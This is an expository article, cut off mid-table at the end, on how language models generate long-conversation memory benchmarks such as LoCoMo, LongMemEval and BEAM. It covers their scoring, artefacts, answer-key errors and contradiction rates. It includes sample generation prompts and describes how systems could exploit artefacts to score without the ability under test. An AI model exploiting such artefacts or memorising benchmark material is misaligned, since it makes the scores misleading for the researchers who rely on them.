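# Long-conversation benchmarks written by language models: how they are built and how far their scores can be trusted

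## What a machine-written conversation benchmark contains

A long-conversation benchmark tests whether an AI system can use what someone told it earlier, sometimes hundreds of messages earlier. Testers give the system a transcript, ask it questions whose answers are in the transcript, and grade the replies. Most of the systems tested are chat assistants that run on large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Many also have a memory component that stores notes from past conversations and looks them up later. In most of these benchmarks, a language model wrote the conversation, and often the questions and correct answers as well.

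Memory needs its own benchmark because a chat assistant can fail to recall details from earlier conversations that its model can use when given the full text. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had people type short histories into ChatGPT, one conversation at a time, and then ask a question in a new chat. ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, answered 58% of 97 questions correctly, while the same model answered 92% correctly when given the complete text. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important details as the chats went on. The test was run in August 2024, and the product has changed since.

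### The parts of a benchmark

Suppose Mara uses an AI assistant while she moves house. In turn 12 she says her lease starts on 1 May, and in turn 240 she says it now starts on 15 May. Later the testers, writing as Mara, ask when her lease starts.

A turn is one message by one speaker. A session is one sitting of conversation, with a date, so turns 12 and 240 may be weeks apart. The history is everything the system receives before the question. The question is called a probing question, and turns 12 and 240 are its evidence turns. The other turns are filler for this question, though some may be evidence for another. The answer key holds the reference answer, 15 May. If a language model wrote the key, and neither a person nor a program fixed it, the key is self-generated ground truth. The model that writes the dialogue or the questions is the generator, and a model that marks replies against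 the key is the judge.

*Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) uses a notation that fits nearly every benchmark of this type. The history is a sequence of turns, T = (t₁, …, tₙ), and the question x is turn n + 1. The system π answers with ŷ = π(x; T), and a scoring function μ compares ŷ with the answer key y to give a score s = μ(x, y, ŷ). A system's result for one ability is its average score on the questions that test that ability.

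The notation π(x; T) does not specify how the system uses the history T. A full-context baseline has all of T in its prompt, while a memory system processes T in advance and answers from what it stored. Wu and colleagues give each session a timestamp and the question a later one. The system receives the sessions one by one, so it has to decide what to keep before it knows the question.

With some choices of μ, a wrong answer can score higher than a right one. *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced the widely used benchmark LoCoMo and scored its answers with F1, a measure of word overlap. Precision P is the share of the reply's words that appear in the key, recall R is the share of the key's words that appear in the reply, and F1 = 2PR / (P + R). Suppose the key is "15 May" and the system replies "Your lease now starts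 on 15 May". The reply contains both words of the key, so R = 1, but only two of its seven words match, so P = 2/7 and F1 is 0.44. The wrong reply "1 May" shares one of its two words with the key and gets 0.5. Maharana and colleagues reduced this problem by taking the keys from the conversation's wording where they could and instructing the systems to answer in those words.

Many later testers use a judge instead. *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2025) reports both F1 and accuracy on LoCoMo, with the small model gpt-4o-mini judging accuracy. Wu and colleagues found that their judge agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time. Tavakoli and colleagues had people break each ideal answer into "nuggets", single criteria that a reply must meet. The judge scores each nugget 0, 0.5 or 1. Mara's question might have two nuggets: the lease starts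 on 15 May, and the date used to be 1 May.

### What the questions ask for

Benchmarks sort their questions by what the system has to do with the evidence. Showing the main types requires a few more details in Mara's history. The session containing turn 12 is dated 3 March, and the session containing turn 240 is dated 14 April. In turn 90, in a session between those two, Mara mentions that her removal van comes on 12 May.

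- Single-fact recall: "When does my van come?" Turn 90 alone gives the answer.
- Combining sessions: "Will my lease have started when the van comes?" The system needs turns 90 and 240, and the answer is no, the van is three days early.
- Time reasoning: "How long after I first gave you the lease date did I correct it?" The answer, six weeks, appears in no turn. The system has to work it out from the session dates.
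- Updated facts: "When does my lease start?" Turn 12 is now a trap, because it matches the question at least as well as turn 240 does.
- Questions to decline: "How much is my deposit?" Plenty of turns are about the flat and none gives the figure, so the right reply is that Mara never mentioned it.

The correct answer depends on both the question and the history. If Mara's history ended at turn 200, the correct answer to the same question about the lease would change to 1 May.

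These five types are the five abilities in LongMemEval, under slightly different names. Other benchmarks use different categories. LoCoMo has no category for updated facts, but it has one for questions that mix what a speaker said with general knowledge. BEAM, by Tavakoli and colleagues, tests ten abilities, including resolving contradictions. If Mara had claimed in turn 240 that her lease had always started on 15 May, the history would contain a contradiction rather than an update, and a good assistant would point it out. Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong (2025), in *ConvoMem Benchmark*, include cases where the user never refers back to the relevant fact. For example, if a user mentions breaking an ankle and weeks later asks for weekend ideas, the assistant should not suggest a hike.

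Of LoCoMo's 1,986 questions, 446 are unanswerable, and the system should decline them. Maharana and colleagues gave gpt-4-turbo the entire history, and it scored 72.3 on single-fact questions and 15.7 on unanswerable ones. Llama 3 70B, which could fit only about a quarter of an average history, scored 17.0 on single-fact questions and 80.0 on unanswerable ones. A system that has seen little of the conversation will often be right to answer that it does not know, so a high score for declining is meaningful only if the system also has a decent score for recall.

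Many papers skip these questions. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) leaves them out on the grounds that most of the systems it compares do not support them. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) and *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026) score only the remaining 1,540 questions. LoCoMo scores that exclude these questions do not show whether a system invents an answer when the conversation history does not contain one.

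### Why researchers generate the conversations

Messaging platforms hold enormous numbers of long conversations between real people, but *Beyond Goldfish Memory* (Xu, Szlam and Weston, 2021) points out that companies own them and that privacy makes their release implausible. Paying people to produce new ones is expensive, and crowdsourcing jobs typically last only a few minutes, too short for a 240-turn conversation. Maharana and colleagues likewise chose generated text to avoid the "logistical and legal complexities" of collecting real long-term conversations. The privacy argument is strongest in medicine. *Synthesis and Evaluation of Long-term History-aware Medical Dialogue* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) notes that removing identities from clinical text is costly and imperfect, and uses invented patients instead. Each patient has 15 to 20 consultations, totaling about 50,000 tokens (the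 word fragments in which models count text).

Generation also gives the testers control over what the speakers say, which may matter as much as cost for a benchmark. Hu and colleagues write a fictional patient's timeline of illnesses before the dialogues, so they know the date of every diagnosis in advance. BEAM uses index numbers to link each point in a conversation's plan to the turns that carry it out. If Mara were a generated character, the move to 15 May would be a line in such a plan, and the testers could get the answer key and the evidence turns from it with almost no extra work. With a real transcript, someone would have to read to the end to make sure that the date never moved again. BEAM's conversations were too long for this to be practical, so the annotators who rated them read samples from the beginning, middle and end.

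Benchmark builders control what a conversation contains only to the extent that the generator follows their plan. In LoCoMo, human annotators had to edit nearly 15% of the turns.

### From crowdworkers to generators

This line of work began with Multi-Session Chat, a dataset written by people. Xu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to play characters over as many as five sessions. The gaps of hours or days between sessions were pretend, and different workers might play the same character in different sessions, since keeping the same pair together for long was not feasible. Reading all the earlier sessions soon took too long, so other workers wrote summaries for the players to consult. Even this human-written data therefore simulated a long acquaintance. The dataset had no probing questions, and Xu and colleagues instead measured how well a model predicted the next message and had people rate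 its chat.

In *Conversation Chronicles*, Jang, Boo and Kim (2023) replaced the crowdworkers with ChatGPT. They gave it linked events, a relationship between the speakers and a time gap of up to a couple of years, and collected 200,000 five-session episodes. Human raters scored a sample of these above a sample from Multi-Session Chat on coherence, consistency and the handling of time. At first, the change increased the number of episodes but not their average length.

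LoCoMo introduced long conversations, in which two language-model agents discuss months of invented life events. The agents' personalities are based on short character sketches that crowdworkers had written years earlier. By then researchers had also moved from testing next-message prediction to asking questions with definite answers, which measure memory more directly. LongMemEval replaced the two friends with a user and an assistant, and it is long because it surrounds the few sessions that contain the evidence with unrelated ones. BEAM includes conversations of up to ten million tokens. *AgentMemBench* (2026) still uses the older data, testing memory strategies on both Multi-Session Chat and LoCoMo.

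| Dataset and version | Histories | Average turns in each | Tokens in each | Probing questions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Session Chat, test set (2021) | 501 | 66 | 1,614 | none | Xu and colleagues |
| Conversation Chronicles (2023) | 200,000 | 58.5 | 1,055 | none | Jang and colleagues; tokens from Maharana and colleagues |
| LoCoMo, preprint (February 2024) | 50 | 304.9 | 9,209 | 7,512 | Maharana and colleagues |
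| LoCoMo, published (August 2024) | 10 | 588.2 | 16,618 | 1,986 | Maharana and colleagues |
| LongMemEval-S (2024) | 500 | about 50 sessions | about 115,000 | 500 | Wu and colleagues |
| LongMemEval-M (2024) | 500 | 500 sessions | about 1.5 million | 500 | Wu and colleagues |
| BEAM (2025) | 100 | 288 to 20,870 | 128,000 to 10 million | 2,000 | Tavakoli and colleagues |

The two LoCoMo rows cause confusion. One of LoCoMo's creators, posting on GitHub as adymaharana, explained that the published set keeps only the longest of the original 50 conversations. The project's web page, Snap Research's *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, still gives the preprint's averages. So does *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025), which also describes the dialogues as conversations between humans. Pakhomov and colleagues mix the versions, giving ten dialogues in their text and 7,512 questions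 in their table. *AgentMemBench* uses the ten published conversations but takes at most 20 questions from each. A "LoCoMo score" can therefore rest on 1,986 questions, or 1,540, or 200, and readers given only the preprint's description with a score cannot tell which conversations the system saw.

### Validity and artefacts

Validity is how well a score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure. Mara's question is supposed to measure whether a system keeps track of a fact that changed, but a system can answer "15 May" without doing that.

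If the generator begins every planned update with "Actually", a ten-line program could answer Mara's question and most of the other update questions correctly by finding the last message that contains the word and copying out the date. The example of a changed fact that Pakhomov and colleagues print, about a client meeting, does begin that way. Such a pattern is an artefact, a regularity left by the way the data was made, which a system can exploit without having the ability under test. Human writers have patterns too, but these vary from writer to writer, whereas a single generator repeats its own across the entire dataset. Real users would also correct themselves less neatly. Mara might complain about her landlord for three messages and mention the new date somewhere in the middle.

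Filler sessions can also leave artefacts. LongMemEval takes some of its unrelated sessions from public collections of chats, while a different model wrote its evidence sessions and people then edited them. Pakhomov and colleagues object that a system might find the evidence by its style. Tavakoli and colleagues make a similar complaint about benchmarks that join short sessions from different users, since the joins are easy to spot. Both groups were introducing a rival dataset, and they identify cues that a system could use but do not show that any system has used them.

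Validity can also fail when a correct answer is marked wrong. If the generator improvises and has Mara mention in turn 260 that the lease has slipped again, to 20 May, but the answer key still gives 15 May, a system that correctly answers 20 May loses the mark. Mistakes in answer keys are common enough to matter. *We audited LoCoMo*, an audit by penfieldlabs, put them at 6.4% of that benchmark's answers.

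A model can answer some questions correctly without remembering the conversation. A no-history control tests for this by having a model answer x without seeing T, so its score can come only from guesswork or from hints in the wording of the questions. Few models would guess 15 May, but random guessing would be right half the time on the yes-or-no question about the van.

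## Continuing a dialogue turn by turn

A simple way to build a long history is to have a language model add one message at a time. The builder gives the model a seed dialogue, which may be no more than a greeting, and instructions for each speaker. The model writes the next turn, a program checks it and appends it, and the cycle repeats until the dialogue reaches its target length.

```
dialogue = seed dialogue
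while dialogue is shorter than the target length:
    speaker = whoever did not write the last turn
    repeat up to K times:
        turn = model(instructions for speaker, dialogue)
        if turn passes every check: stop trying
    if no attempt passed: keep the best one, or abandon the dialogue
    append turn to dialogue
```

Every accepted turn becomes input for later turns, so a mistake that gets past the checks stays in the history and the model builds on it. Suppose one turn in a hundred contains such a mistake, independently of the others. A ten-turn chat is then free of mistakes about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), and a 240-turn history about 9% of the time (0.99²⁴⁰ ≈ 0.09).

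### One model or two

A single model can write every turn, switching between Mara and the assistant. Or the builder can run two instances, one told to play Mara and one told to be a helpful assistant, and pass messages between them. Developers train chat models to write the assistant's side, so the program usually swaps the labels for the instance playing Mara. Mara's earlier messages then appear as the model's own output, and the assistant's appear as incoming messages.

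The main advantage of using two instances is that they can have different information. If one model writes both sides from a plan, its prompt already contains the later change of date when it writes the assistant's reply in turn 13. The assistant might then advise Mara to hold off booking a van, though nothing in the conversation gives a reason to wait. With two instances, only the one playing Mara needs the plan. BEAM does this with the current stage of the plan, which it includes in the simulated user's prompt but not in the assistant's.

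Some builders ask for a whole conversation in one call instead of generating it turn by turn. *Don't Stop the Multi-Party! On Generating Synthetic Written Multi-Party Conversations with Constraints* (Penzo, Guerini and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on written group chats. The instructions set the number of speakers (four to six), the number of messages (15), how many speakers took each side of an argument, and a machine-readable output format. Each of four small models produced 102,600 chats by each method. Qwen2.5 met all these constraints in 20% of the chats it wrote in one call and 78% of those it wrote turn by turn. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 15% and 67%.

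Much of the gap came from simple errors, such as the wrong number of speakers. Qwen2.5 got that number right 39% of the time when it wrote the whole conversation in one call, and more than 99% of the time when it wrote turn by turn, with separate prompts for the speaker, then the people addressed, then the message. Ministral, however, did badly with both methods and slightly worse turn by turn. Human and model raters found that both methods could produce good conversations, and that the choice of model mattered more than the method.

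For *EverMemBench*, a benchmark of workplace group chats, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead generate each group's messages for a whole day in one call, because errors accumulate when a model writes turn by turn and because a model can plan the day's exchange better as a whole. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is much stronger than the four models that Penzo and colleagues tested and so probably less likely to lose count of its speakers. The full history runs for months, so their method still builds it in a loop, one day at a time.

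### What the format rules prevent

A prompt for the next turn usually includes a list of rules about form. Each rule is meant to prevent a specific flaw in the transcript, and a program can check most of the rules with little compute.

| Rule | What can go wrong without it | A cheap check |
|---|---|---|
| Strict alternation | The assistant answers its own message | Compare the speaker with the previous one |
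| Speaker labels | A question about who said something has no definite answer | Accept only names from a fixed list |
| One turn per call | The model writes Mara's message and then the assistant's reply too | Reject output with a second label |
| Length limit | Messages grow into essays and use up the token budget before the planned facts come up | Count words |
| No narration | "She sighs and checks her calendar" enters the history as if Mara had typed it | Search for brackets, asterisks and "she" |
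| No early goodbye | The speakers part at turn 30 of 240 and the rest is farewells | Search for farewell phrases outside a session's last turns |
| Machine-readable output | The program stores "Here is the next message:" as part of the message | Parse the output and reject it if parsing fails |

For turn 240, in which Mara gives her new lease date, the prompt might look like this:

```
You are Mara. You are moving house and chatting with an AI assistant.
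Today is 14 April. Your landlord has just moved the start of your
lease to 15 May.
```

Conversation so far: [turns 1 to 239]

Write Mara's next message.
- One message, at most 40 words. Do not write the assistant's reply.
- Only what Mara types: no actions, no stage directions, no comments.
- Give the new date once. Mention no other date.
- Do not end the conversation.
Return JSON with two fields: "speaker" (always "Mara") and "text".
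```

Suppose the model returns valid JSON with "Mara" as the speaker and the text "Thanks for letting me know, Mara! I've changed your lease start to 15 May. Is there anything else I can help with?" The output parses, the label is correct, the message has fewer than 40 words and the date appears once. But the text is a reply from the assistant, so if the program appends it, the history will contain the new date but no message in which Mara gives it.

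Catching this requires checking the message's content. A crude rule would reject any message in which Mara addresses Mara by name, and a second model could judge which speaker the text sounds like. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) uses a simple rule of this kind. Its simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and a program fails the user's next turn if it contains one or two of the answer options. Such a turn is an attempt to answer, while a turn with all the options just repeats the question.

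Retrying a failed turn does not always produce one that passes. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) generates users who disclose personal matters at a planned depth, and allows up to 12 attempts per turn. A turn must match the planned depth, avoid leaking the user's character description and pass a style check. At the depth with the most failures, 1,193 of 5,040 turns (23.7%) used up all 12 attempts, and the pipeline kept a failed attempt as a fallback. Most of these fallbacks were only one level too deep or too shallow. Still, a dataset can contain many failed turns even when every turn was checked, so the share of fallbacks is worth publishing.

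The alternative is to discard the whole conversation. *RankJudge* (2026) generates pairs of conversations that differ by one planted flaw, and drops a pair if the simulated user departs from the plan, if the flaw turns up in the wrong turn, or if a second flaw appears. This keeps the data clean, but at the 1% error rate assumed above, a perfect checker would throw away about ten of every eleven 240-turn histories.

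Builders can reduce the waste by checking one session at a time. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) generates sessions of about 16 turns, using separate models for user and assistant and a planned sequence of opening, exploration, disclosure of a fact and closing. A session is accepted only if three models all judge that it expresses the intended fact and adds no others. If any model rejects it, that model's feedback is used in a new attempt. People then read a random 5% of each character's conversations and reject the whole batch if they find a single inconsistency.

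### How BEAM writes its turns

Tavakoli and colleagues depart from the basic loop by writing most of the user's messages before the assistant has replied. They start from a plan that divides the story into dated stages, each with a list of bullet points. A program splits each stage's bullets into consecutive batches, and Llama 3.3 70B writes a fixed number of user messages for each batch. When the model worked from a whole stage at once, its questions tended to be repetitive or poor. For a general conversation of one million tokens, they use 10 stages, 10 batches per stage and 9 messages per batch, which gives 900 user messages. Coding and mathematics conversations have 600, because code and calculations take up more tokens.

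The prompt for these messages requires the model to use every name, number and place in the batch exactly once, and to refer back with words such as "it" or "my choice". It forbids topics from earlier batches and calls for contractions, slang and filler words. In coding conversations, 85% of the messages must include a substantial block of code. Each message ends with an arrow and the number of the bullet it is based on, which the builders use to link the plan to its turns.

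The assistant's side comes next. For each prepared user message, the program runs these steps:

1. The assistant model replies.
2. A detector decides whether the reply asks the user something specific. "What's your budget for this trip?" counts and "Any questions?" does not. If the reply does ask, a simulated user answers and the assistant replies again, at most twice.
3. A second detector decides whether a real user would want to follow up, because something is missing, confusing or impossible to act on. If so, the simulated user asks and the assistant replies, at most twice.
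4. The program moves on to the next prepared message.

Tavakoli and colleagues tried caps of two, three and five on the assistant's questions and chose two because it produced more realistic dialogues. With both caps at two, one prepared message can lead to at most five user messages and five replies.

This order limits the user's ability to react. Suppose the plan has Mara ask what to do first now that she has a lease date, and then whether to tell her energy company. Even if the assistant's first reply includes a full paragraph on energy companies, Mara still asks about them, because the program wrote her question before the reply existed. If the assistant gets her lease date wrong, she can correct it only in the follow-up step, whose detector mostly checks whether she has what she needs to proceed. The assistant's questions may also go unanswered if it asks them after the cap has run out,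 or in reply to a follow-up, when the program no longer runs the question detector.

An average one-million-token conversation in BEAM has 1,067 user messages, of which 842 are prepared, 105 answer the assistant's questions and 120 are follow-ups. Prepared messages make up between 74% and 79% of user messages at all four conversation lengths, so in roughly three quarters of their messages, BEAM users cannot respond to what the assistant has just written.

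This is partly a strength for a memory test, because the planned facts come up in the planned order whatever the assistant writes. But the assistant's advice has little effect on what happens next. If the assistant suggested that Mara ask her landlord for a later date, she could not adopt the idea in a later prepared message unless the plan happened to contain it. A BEAM conversation is therefore a weak source of questions about how earlier advice led to a decision. The resulting breaks in the conversation do not seem to bother readers much, though. Two annotators who read samples of every conversation gave an average of 4.53 out of 5 for coherence and flow, a rating that covered abrupt shifts.

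The answering step has a different weakness. The simulated user is prompted to look for the answer in the plan and, if it isn't there, to make one up that is consistent with the story. Each invented answer adds a fact to the history that is not in the plan.

Tavakoli and colleagues' prompts also guard against specific failures. Several tell the model to respond only in English, and the assistant's prompt forbids switching to Chinese in the middle of a sentence, a rule probably written after someone saw it happen.

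### When models talk to each other

When two language models talk to each other, no person is there to notice if something goes wrong. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured what happens in these conversations.

Models play the user less well than they play the assistant. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) tested how well models hold the user's role in *Flipping the Dialogue*. In 2,000 trials, the user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it was unsure and asked for the answer. A simulated user that stays in role should not supply it. When prompted to play a user, GPT-4o answered its own question in 61% of trials, Llama 3 8B in 37% and GPT-4o-mini in 20%. Two models the researchers trained on real users' messages did so in 6% and 9% of trials. In a second test, the assistant tried to change the subject, and the prompted models went along with it in 11% to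 45% of trials. Both tests were designed to provoke failures, so these rates overstate how often a model would slip out of the user's role in an ordinary chat. The tests also used models from 2024. But GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini on both tests, so a more capable assistant is not necessarily a better simulated user.

*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) studied unprovoked failures over whole conversations. Its agents bought hotel rooms, cars and supplies from one another in more than 2,500 conversations. An agent counted as echoing if it dropped its own role and took on its partner's language or aims, as when a customer begins to talk like the hotel's agent. This happened in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the setting. GPT-4o identified the echoing and agreed with human reviewers 91% of the time.

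Echoing typically began after seven or eight agent turns and became more likely as the conversation went on. Conversations were limited to 12 turns per agent, so a benchmark of several hundred turns runs far past the range the study covered. But buying and selling is not much like chatting to an assistant, and in the closest setting, a medical consultation, echoing was much rarer: 2% for GPT-5, 15% to 18% for Gemini 2.5, 30% for Llama 3.1 8B, and none for the other models.

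The obvious remedies did little. Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in roughly two thirds of conversations when its instructions spelled out whose interests it represented. Models that reason before they answer echoed in 32.8% of conversations, against 37.7% for those that do not. Reminding agents of their role every few turns disrupted the conversation. Requiring each agent to state its role in one field and write its message in another helped most, reducing echoing to 9%. But that test covered only GPT and Claude Sonnet models. It excluded Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the highest rates, because Gemini models could not combine tools with structured output, so the 9% should not be compared with the 70% peak.

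Repetition is another risk. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) let two models respond to each other from a seed sentence, and many of the conversations became repetitive after some steps. Once that began, each model kept producing text similar to what it received. The models had no instructions, and a 50-token limit cut off many sentences, so this setup is close to a worst case. A builder can guard against repetition by comparing each new turn with the previous few and rejecting near-copies.

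Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found a slower kind of convergence in 20-turn debates. When a model debated a copy of itself, its messages drifted toward a style characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. When different models debated, some passed their habits on to their partners. Claude Haiku had a strong influence, for example through its comments on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Using different models for Mara and the assistant therefore does not guarantee that their voices will still be distinct by the end.

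Some of the evidence for distinct styles is weaker than it looks. Ko and Geiping take the average squared distance between a model's final messages and those of the nearest other model, divide it by the spread of the model's own final messages, and treat a ratio above one as a sign of separation. But that average squared distance is the sum of both models' spreads and the squared distance between their averages, so the ratio exceeds one for any data with some variation. Their plots, in which conversations start together and separate by model, are better evidence, as are their repeated runs, which end in similar places.

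Models are also bad at ending conversations. Naous and colleagues used an F1 score to compare where simulated users ended a conversation with where real people had ended it. Assistant models prompted to play the user scored between 1 and 15 out of 100, although their instructions told them how to end the conversation. The best model trained to simulate users scored 64. When two models can't stop, they tend to start thanking each other. Ko and Geiping recount Anthropic's report that copies of Claude Opus 4 talking to each other moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to near-wordless symbols in over 90% of conversations. A builder with a target of 240 turns can avoid this by having the program control when each session ends and by planning a closing phase, as Uddin and colleagues do.

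### Keeping answers out of the other turns

A turn can be natural, in role and well formed and still damage the test. For example, a question might ask whether Mara's lease will have started when the van comes, which requires combining turns 90 and 240 from different sessions. If the assistant sums up in turn 245 that the van comes on 12 May and the lease starts on 15 May, that turn alone is enough to answer the question. A good assistant would offer this kind of summary, so making the dialogue more natural can make the question easier. BEAM's rule of mentioning each detail once applies only to the prepared user messages, and its prompt for the assistant has no equivalent.

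*Jarvis* (2026) checks generated turns more strictly than the other pipelines here. The benchmark tests whether an assistant listening to a group speaks up at the right moments, and its main conversation runs to 220 turns with 20 planned events, such as a question that nobody present can answer. The pipeline withholds from the generator any fact that would answer an event. A validator then checks that every number in a turn is on an approved list and that only the turn that sets up an event states a correct answer. The program rejects and regenerates any turn that fails.

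In Mara's case, a list of approved numbers would stop the assistant from writing "15 May" in turn 245 but not "the middle of next month". Withholding facts is more reliable where possible, because a model cannot repeat a date that was never in its input. An assistant helping Mara plan her move needs the date, though, so for ordinary chats a builder has to rely on checks.

Images need a similar gate. In *OmniMemBench* (2026), where users share pictures and other files, the dialogue may refer to "this photo from the hiking trip" but may not describe what the photo shows. The generator works from a full caption of each file, but the caption never enters the dialogue, and the question asks about a detail that the caption records and the dialogue omits. To test the gate, *OmniMemBench* removed all the files and had four text-only models answer the questions.

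The test question can leak too. If Mara asks about her lease date in turn 250, the assistant's answer in turn 251 becomes a fresh copy of the evidence. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places 150 test queries at the end of longer conversations with a simulated user. In one version the earlier turns build toward the query, and in the other they are unrelated to it. The first version is riskier because a simulated user building toward a question may ask it too soon. A builder can guard against this by having a second model read each conversation and reject any in which the question comes up before the end.

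### More than two speakers

With two speakers, the program always knows who is next. In a group chat, someone has to choose the next speaker and whom the message addresses, and a builder has to check both choices because either can be wrong. Penzo and colleagues require that only listed participants speak, that each of them speaks at least once, that nobody sends a message to themselves, and that messages address only people who speak at some point. They also require the first message to address everyone, so that no participant is cut off from the rest.

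Speaker labels also matter more when several people share a chat with the assistant. If Mara and a flatmate are both in the chat and one of them writes "I can't move in until the 20th", the answer to a later question depends on whose name is on the message. Swapping a label in a two-person chat usually makes the text sound wrong, but in a shared chat the conversation can still make sense while the answer key is wrong.

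Hu, Chen and colleagues give each project in their simulated company a team of 20 to 60 employees in three group chats, and some people belong to more than one. Each employee has a rank, a department, a role, a list of skills and a writing style. After the model writes a day's chat, one check confirms that the right people discussed the right tasks, another compares each message with its writer's profile, and a third ensures that tasks neither finish early nor run late without a reason. The model regenerates the chat until it passes all three.

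In *Jarvis*, the plan fixes the positions of the key turns. When a speaker is due to correct their own mistake, someone else replies briefly right after the mistake, and the speaker corrects it in the following turn.

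## Keeping a long dialogue consistent

A turn can stay in role, meet every format rule and still contradict something from 300 turns earlier. Suppose Mara says in turn 40 that her new flat is on the second floor, then complains in turn 350 about carrying boxes up to the fourth. The question "Which floor is my flat on?" now has two answers in the dialogue, and the answer key will contain at most one of them.

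### Why contradictions accumulate

Contradictions accumulate in a turn-by-turn dialogue, as other mistakes do. If each turn has a 0.5% chance of contradicting something earlier, a dialogue of 600 turns, about the length of a LoCoMo conversation, has a probability of only 0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05 of containing no contradictions. The average dialogue would contain three.

This calculation assumes that contradictions are independent and that every turn carries the same risk, and neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. Later turns have more earlier turns to contradict. If the risk grows in proportion to the number of earlier turns but still averages 0.5% over 600 turns, the result hardly changes, but a 1,200-turn dialogue has twelve contradictions on average instead of six. Contradictions may also cluster in some dialogues. If half the dialogues have a risk of 0.9% per turn and the other half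 0.1%, the average is still three contradictions per dialogue, but 28% of dialogues have none.

The closest measurements come from stories. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave a range of models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and had o4-mini look for passages that contradicted each other. The number of contradictions grew roughly in proportion to length, which fits a constant risk of contradiction per word better than a rising one. *ConWriter* (2026), a method for generating long stories, also treats length as a risk factor but does not assume that errors per word rise with it.

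The rates ranged from 0.113 contradictions per 10,000 words for GPT-5 with reasoning to 3.664 for LongAlign-13B, a small model trained for long texts. At about three quarters of a word per token, a LoCoMo conversation has some 12,500 words, so three contradictions would be 2.4 per 10,000 words. The 0.5% assumption is therefore plausible for a weak model and much too pessimistic for a strong one. At GPT-5's rate, about one LoCoMo-sized conversation in seven would contain a contradiction. But a conversation of ten million tokens, like BEAM's longest, would contain about 85, if the rate held over a text hundreds of times longer than the stories.

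The true rates are probably higher than these. When Li and colleagues tested their checker on 1,000 errors that a model had planted in stories, it found 55% of them, and 88% of the errors it flagged were real. If both percentages hold for natural errors, the true rate is about 1.6 times the reported one.

Most of the contradictions concerned facts and details or the timeline, which memory benchmarks also test. They tended to appear long after the passages they contradicted. For contradictions about dates, the average gap was 30% of the story's length, compared with only 5% for slips in narrative perspective. Stories with factual errors also tended to have errors of character and setting, but the correlations were modest (0.30 and 0.26) and may come partly from pooling strong and weak models.

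### Deciding the facts in advance

Checking a finished 600-turn dialogue for contradictions means comparing every turn with every other, about 180,000 pairs. If the builder writes down the facts first, a checker can compare each turn with that record, which takes only 600 comparisons. The generator can also consult the record while it writes. Most remedies for contradictions use some form of this record, but they protect only the facts it contains.

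LoCoMo starts with the people. Maharana and colleagues had gpt-3.5-turbo expand each character sketch of four or five sentences into a full persona, with details such as a name, age, job, family and habits. Another model then wrote an event graph for each speaker, with up to 25 events over six to twelve months. Every event has a date, an identifier and a list of the earlier events that caused it. The first three events are independent of one another. The model then adds events in batches of three, each caused by one or more events already in the graph. In this format, part of Mara's graph might look like this:

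```
{"id": "E1", "date": "3 March",  "caused_by": [],
 "event": "signs a lease that starts on 1 May"}
{"id": "E2", "date": "28 March", "caused_by": ["E1"],
 "event": "books a removal van for 12 May"}
{"id": "E3", "date": "14 April", "caused_by": ["E1"],
 "event": "landlord moves the start of the lease to 15 May"}
{"id": "E4", "date": "16 April", "caused_by": ["E2", "E3"],
 "event": "rents storage space for 12 to 15 May"}
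```

The causal links help keep later sessions consistent with earlier events. Mara needs storage because of two earlier events, so a late-April session that mentions the storage will tend to agree with both. Writing a few events at a time was a compromise between running time and a coherent timeline.

A program can check some properties of such a graph. *MemoryDocDataSet* (2026), whose benchmark combines conversations with long documents, checks that its event graphs contain no cycles and that everything they refer to exists before any dialogue is written. Requiring every cause to have an earlier date than its effect makes cycles impossible. These checks don't test whether the events make sense together. An event caused by E1 in which Mara unpacks in her new flat on 10 May would pass, although she doesn't get the keys until the 15th.

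Builders use models or people to catch such errors. In *M3Exam* (2026), a benchmark in which users share images and documents, a model checks the timeline for contradictions and for events that do not suit the persona. It repairs only the events it flagged, and a person then spot-checks the result. For their medical dialogues, Hu, Dai and colleagues had people review the list linking diseases to their complications, including whether the order and spacing of events were clinically plausible. When they removed this guidance, the similarity between the patient records and their source material fell from 0.64 to 0.44.

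BEAM uses larger plans because its conversations are longer, and one plan is enough for a million tokens of conversation. Tavakoli and colleagues begin with a topic, a user profile, a timeline and a graph of the user's family and friends, with rules such as plausible age gaps between parents and children. A model adds 15 to 20 "narratives", threads such as career progress that run through the whole conversation, and then writes the plan's dated stages and bullet points, which describe how the threads develop.

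A dialogue of ten million tokens is built from ten plans. The plans either cover successive periods of the user's life, such as a trip abroad and then a job search, or divide one long episode into preparation, events and aftermath. When the model writes a plan, it is given a summary of the earlier plans and an outline of the later ones, so it can have the user book a ticket in the second plan for the dates of a trip in the fourth. Parents, partners and children stay the same in all ten plans, while new acquaintances are introduced gradually.

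### What the generator sees

To write a new session, a model needs both the plan and what the speakers have actually said, which it usually gets in condensed form. For EverMemBench, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026, *Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues*) condense past dialogue by the week and the month. The other papers use different methods.

| Dataset | Fixed before the dialogue | What the generator sees of earlier dialogue |
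|---|---|---|
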